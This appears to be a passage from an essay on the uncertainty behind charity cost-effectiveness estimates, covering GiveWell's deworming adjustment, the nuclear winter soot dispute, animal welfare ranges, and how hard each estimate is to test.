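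Researchers have argued about the experiment for years. In July 2015 a journal published two reanalyses of Miguel and Kremer's original paper, and Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, updated its deworming review at the same time. Part of the argument was about children who hadn't taken the pills. According to the Center for Global Development, Miguel and Kremer had found that these children also attended school more, even in nearby schools, perhaps because treated children spread fewer worms. If so, each pill does more good than it seems to. GiveWell's *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* (2015) concluded that the new papers didn't change its overall view, and GiveWell kept recommending deworming charities.

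Donors couldn't learn much about income from the reanalyses, because the original paper was about attendance and health. Reworking the same data also can't show whether the pills would have the same effect elsewhere.

Some further evidence from Busia is consistent with the main result, though it comes from the same place and period. In a second experiment, researchers charged parents for the pills at some of the schools, chosen at random. Take-up fell by about 80%, and pupils from these schools later earned less, by roughly the amount the main result would predict. Children who were babies when their communities received treatment did better on cognitive tests ten years later.

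The evidence from outside Busia has weakened. GiveWell used to cite a study from Uganda, where children in treated areas did better at reading and arithmetic, and another of an early twentieth-century campaign against hookworm in the American South. Four more years of data made the Ugandan result statistically indistinguishable from zero. David Roodman, an adviser to GiveWell, reanalysed the American data and found that the evidence for a lasting benefit no longer held up. Nobody has independently reproduced the gain in income.

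Busia was also unusual because severe flooding during the experiment left many children with heavy infections, so they had more to gain from treatment than most children do today. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) mentions an explanation unrelated to worms: the promise of pills may have led parents to send their children to school more often, and the habit may have lasted. GiveWell (2017) considered several reasons why the result might not apply elsewhere, including how little deworming seems to help in the short run, and decided that none was decisive.

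### From 11% to 1.4%

GiveWell allows for these doubts with a *replicability adjustment*, its best guess at how much of the measured effect would appear if someone could repeat the experiment perfectly under the same conditions. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that, without the experiment, GiveWell would have expected deworming in Busia to raise incomes by about 1%. The experiment found an increase of about 11%, and GiveWell raised its estimate only to 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect.

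This is the shrinking towards a prior that GiveWell recommended in 2011, and the optimizer's curse is one more reason for it, since donors are more likely to notice a result that is too high. Under the formula for combining an estimate with a prior, the experiment would get a weight of only about 4%:

0.04 × 10.9% + 0.96 × 1% = 1.4%

GiveWell's own method is less formal. It draws on an estimate built up from possible mechanisms (such as better nutrition), a rough Bayesian calculation and an overall judgement.

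A second reduction allows for the fact that children in today's programmes have fewer worms than the children in Busia had. GiveWell describes these two adjustments as the largest deductions in its deworming model. For Deworm the World, a programme run by the charity Evidence Action, the second one averaged about 0.12 in one version of the model. The expected gain in income was then

10.9% × 0.13 × 0.12 = 0.17%

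An adult on $1,000 a year would gain $1.70 a year, or $68 over a working life of 40 years. That could still be a very good use of money, because children in the schools that started earlier got only about 2.4 more years of treatment than the others, which would cost a dollar or two.

GiveWell (2025) cites an earlier estimate that Deworm the World's work in most of the Nigerian states it supports did 11 to 15 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. Nearly all of that benefit is extra income, so a donor can roughly estimate how the figure would change if she assumed a different effect in Busia.

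| Assumption | Effect on income in Busia | Good done, compared with cash |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment at face value | 10.9% | 85–115 times |
| GiveWell's estimate | 1.4% | 11–15 times |
| GiveWell's prior, without the experiment | 1% | 8–11 times |
| A prior of 0.1%, with 4% weight on the experiment | 0.5% | 4–6 times |

Taking the experiment at face value would make deworming look nearly eight times as good. But ignoring it lowers GiveWell's estimate by less than a third, while starting from a more sceptical prior lowers it by more than half. GiveWell has already discounted the experiment so heavily that its estimate depends more on the prior, which its staff built from evidence on weight gain and other possible mechanisms. Cohen admits that this involved several subjective judgements. A critic of GiveWell's conclusion on deworming should therefore ask how its staff arrived at the prior's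 1%.

The difference affects funding decisions. When GiveWell made its 2025 grant, it wanted programmes to do at least ten times as much good as its benchmark, so the experiment's result could determine whether a programme qualified. GiveWell (2026) reports that it has since lowered the threshold from eight times the benchmark to six.

Other evaluators have found problems that the 13% doesn't cover. SoGive worried that some dewormed workers get better jobs that other people would otherwise have had. It therefore counted only the gains from self-employment, which were $41 a year compared with $81 from wages. This cut the measured effect from 10.9% to 3.7% before any other discount. SoGive's final estimate was that deworming is 6 to 10 times as good as cash, while GiveWell's was 12 to 19 times.

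The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* reports that the measured benefit of deworming shrank from one survey to the next. If it keeps shrinking by about 12% a year, the total benefit is 60% smaller than if it stayed constant. GiveWell accepted the criticism but reduced its estimate by only 10%. It thought the decline might reflect chance or changes in how the surveys measured income, so it gave equal weight to a constant effect and a declining one. It had also applied its sceptical prior to each survey separately, which flattened the decline, giving effects of 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%.

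GiveWell no longer treats deworming as a high priority, mainly for reasons unrelated to the old dispute. The programmes are small for the staff time they require, and in Kenya the share of children with intestinal worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22. GiveWell had assumed in its model that, without its money, children would face the same risk of infection as before the programmes began, which probably made continued treatment look better than it was. The replicability adjustment didn't correct this mistake because it accounts only for doubts about the experiment, not for how many children have worms now.

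A published range can also leave out the main doubt. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) estimates that its grants for deworming in India did 8 times as much good as its benchmark, with a range from 2 to 16. The range reflects uncertainty about how many more children received pills because of the grants, but GiveWell didn't revisit its assumption about lifetime income for that estimate.

Donors may never see these adjustments. Evidence Action's *Giving Multiplier × Deworm the World* advertises a return of $169 for every dollar. That figure isn't directly comparable with GiveWell's multiples, but a donor should find out how much of the Kenyan result it assumes before comparing it with a figure for another cause.

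### Two groups and one war

In a nuclear war, burning cities would send up soot. If enough reached the stratosphere, it could block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail in countries that took no part in the war. Toon, Bardeen, Robock and colleagues modelled a war in which India attacks cities with 100 nuclear weapons and Pakistan uses 150. They estimated that the attacks would kill 50 to 125 million people and that the fires could release 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot. That soot would cool the world's surface by 2–5°C and reduce rain and snowfall by 15–30%.

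Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, found far less climate harm from a smaller war between the same countries. In their simulations, most of the soot stayed low in the atmosphere, and temperature changes were limited, brief and mostly around the Arctic. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designed its first nuclear weapons.

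The size of the war can't explain the whole disagreement. The Nautilus Institute's *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* compares the Los Alamos study with a 2014 study by researchers at Rutgers, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Both studies assumed a hundred weapons of 15 kilotons, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but reached different conclusions. They differed on how much soot the fires would make and what kind of fires they would be.

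A 2025 report that Congress requested, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, gives the basic calculation:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel

If each of these four numbers could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be off by a factor of 16. The amount of fuel, for example, is hard to estimate. Toon's group assumed that it rises in proportion to population, at about 11 tonnes per person in a 2007 paper, while Reisner's group based its estimate on land use. A later survey of Washington, D.C., found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on the type of district.

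The height of the smoke matters even more. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within a week or so, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay there for years. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) modelled the hundred-weapon war again. According to the National Academies, the team found negligible climate effects when weaker fires sent smoke up 2 to 4 kilometres, and larger effects when the fires were more intense. Researchers could study how intense the fires would be and how high the smoke would rise, though this result doesn't show that either group is right.

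Past fires give each side some support. The 1943 Hamburg firestorm sent smoke up an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, high enough to reach the stratosphere in some conditions. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 absorbed sunlight, warmed and rose from an altitude of 14 kilometres to 30, as soot does in the nuclear winter models. But the fire in Nagasaki burned only about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, possibly because there was less to burn and hills shielded part of the city. Modern cities may burn differently from any of these.

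A donor who counts papers will overestimate how much independent evidence there is. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes how studies of ultraviolet radiation, the oceans and El Niño-like changes all used data from two studies published in 2019. If those two studies overestimated the soot in the stratosphere, the later ones share the error.

The National Academies committee didn't choose between the two groups, run its own models or estimate what any particular war would do. It concluded that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well, but know much less about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn and how societies would react. These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next and rule out precise predictions. Research on the oceans' response relied on a single Earth system model. The committee recommended giving several models the same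 inputs and comparing the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

It also thought many older studies had assumed wars that are no longer realistic, with tens of thousands of powerful warheads. Its own largest scenario used 2,000. At the launch, the National Academies urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That makes sense for describing a typical war, but a donor worried about human extinction needs to know about the extremes, since the worst wars could account for most of the risk.

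Preventing nuclear war would be worthwhile even if Reisner's group is right, because on Toon's figures the attacks themselves would kill tens of millions of people. The case for preparing for a long global winter depends much more on the high projection. Work on crops that tolerate sudden cold, or on food produced without sunlight, would achieve little after a war that barely changed the climate, though it might help after a huge volcanic eruption. The case for ordinary food reserves falls in between, because a war could disrupt trade and farming without causing a nuclear winter.

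Doubt about the models doesn't necessarily make such preparations a bad investment. Suppose they would save 100 million people after a war that caused severe cooling, and nobody otherwise. If a donor thinks a war would have a 50% chance of causing that cooling, the preparations would save 50 million people on average after a war. At 10%, they would still save 10 million. She also has to multiply by the chance of a war and the chance that the preparations would work, and her estimates of those could be much less accurate than the climate models.

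### How many hens is a person worth?

Comparisons between helping animals and helping people depend most on a conversion rate, the animal's *welfare range*. This is the difference between the best and the worst that the animal can feel, usually expressed as a fraction of the same difference for a human. Researchers estimate it from evidence such as how a species responds to injury and how its nervous system works, and they often lower the estimate to allow for the chance that the species feels nothing at all.

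Rethink Priorities, a think tank, produced a widely used set of these estimates. It works on causes from farmed animals to AI governance and announced a Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. In its plans for that year, it expected many large new donors and hoped to help them choose between animal welfare, global health and work on the long-term future. Anyone making that choice by estimated benefit needs a way to compare benefits to animals with benefits to people.

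Suppose $1,000 can improve the lives of 10,000 hens for a year, each by a tenth of a hen's welfare range. The same money could give people ten more years of healthy life, at the $100 a year used earlier for health charities. Count a healthy year as one full human welfare range. All the other figures are invented. If a hen's range is 0.3 of a human's, then

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 300

and the hens gain the equivalent of 300 human years, 30 times as much as the health charity achieves. At a conversion rate of 0.01 the two are equal, and at 0.001 the health charity does ten times as much good. A donor who treats 0.3 as a fixed rate would think the comparison was easy, even though nothing she knows about hen campaigns or hospitals could tell her whether 0.3 was right.

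One participant in an online discussion thought a shrimp's pain might be anywhere from a trillionth as intense as the same type of pain in a human to equally intense. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the median is one in a million, which is also roughly the ratio of a shrimp's neurons to a human's, but the mean is about 3.6%, or 36,000 times higher. Shrimp welfare then looks trivial or extremely important depending on whether a donor uses the median or the mean.

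A donor who maximises expected value would normally use the mean, but this creates another difficulty because the result can depend on whether she measures welfare in human or hen years. Suppose she thinks a hen's welfare range is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.001 of a human's. The mean is about 0.15, so the hen campaign does 15 times as much good as the health charity. If she measures in hen years instead, a human's range is either 3.3 or 1,000 times a hen's, with a mean of about 502. The health charity's ten human years are then worth about 5,020 hen years, roughly five times the campaign's 1,000.

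Philosophers know this as a version of the two-envelope problem. She has changed only the unit she holds fixed while averaging, and her beliefs about hens and people are the same as before. Human units seem more natural, since she knows from experience what human pain is like. But she might also be uncertain how much human suffering matters compared with some common standard, and then neither unit is obviously right.

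She doesn't need the conversion rate for every decision. The rate cancels out when she compares two campaigns for hens, and someone who thinks it is wrong to keep hens in tiny cages can support a campaign on that ground alone. She may also find a charity's unconverted results useful. The participant who gave the range for shrimp proposed reporting how many days of annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating pain a dollar prevents. Those figures are still uncertain, but she can consider them separately from the judgement that a hen's pain counts for a third as much as hers.

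### What could show that a number is wrong?

Deworming has the advantage that researchers could run another trial, but it would have to be very large. The most recent survey in Kenya covered about 4,100 people, and halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. To detect GiveWell's expected effect of 1.4% as reliably as the survey could detect 10.9%, researchers would need about 60 times as many people, or roughly 250,000. For the 0.17% expected in some of today's programmes, they would need about 17 million. They would also have to wait 10 or 20 years for the children to grow up.

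A much smaller trial could still show whether the true effect is anywhere near 11%, which would help donors considerably. Researchers are also surveying the people in the Kenyan experiment again, with detailed questions about what they consume. The survey should give a better measure of their living standards, but it won't show whether deworming works elsewhere.

Nobody can run a trial of nuclear winter, but scientists can test parts of the calculation by mapping the fuel in cities, measuring smoke from large fires and running several models on the same war. Similarly, researchers can test how AI systems behave, but not how likely extinction is. The physics of smoke gives nuclear winter research a firmer theory than any available for AI, but predictions about what governments would do in a war and how people would respond to a famine are about as hard to check as predictions about AI.

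Welfare ranges are harder to test than p(doom). If people build superintelligence, they may find out whether it kills them, even if too late to help. No comparable event would show how a hen's best day compares with a human's. If a second team scored the same traits and got the same answer, that would show that the method is consistent, but not that the traits measure the strength of feelings.

GiveWell adjusts its estimates for the quality of the evidence, even when the evidence is good, which is still unusual outside global health. According to SoGive, which calculates its own adjustment for deworming, GiveWell multiplies the effect of the Against Malaria Foundation's nets by 0.95, because several trials support them, and the effect of deworming by 0.13. Estimates for animals often include the probability that a species is sentient, but that is only one of several doubts about the conversion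 rate between animal and human welfare. The National Academies recommended comparing models of nuclear winter but didn't propose a discount in the meantime. Published estimates of existential risk have no such discount either, as titotal complained.

A donor can't simply apply GiveWell's 13% to AI and turn a 10% risk into 1.3%. GiveWell got its figure by comparing a surprising experiment with other evidence about what deworming does to children. She would need similar evidence about AI to set a prior, and the two groups in the eight-week study couldn't agree on one. A p(doom) may already include its author's doubts, in which case a further discount would count them twice.
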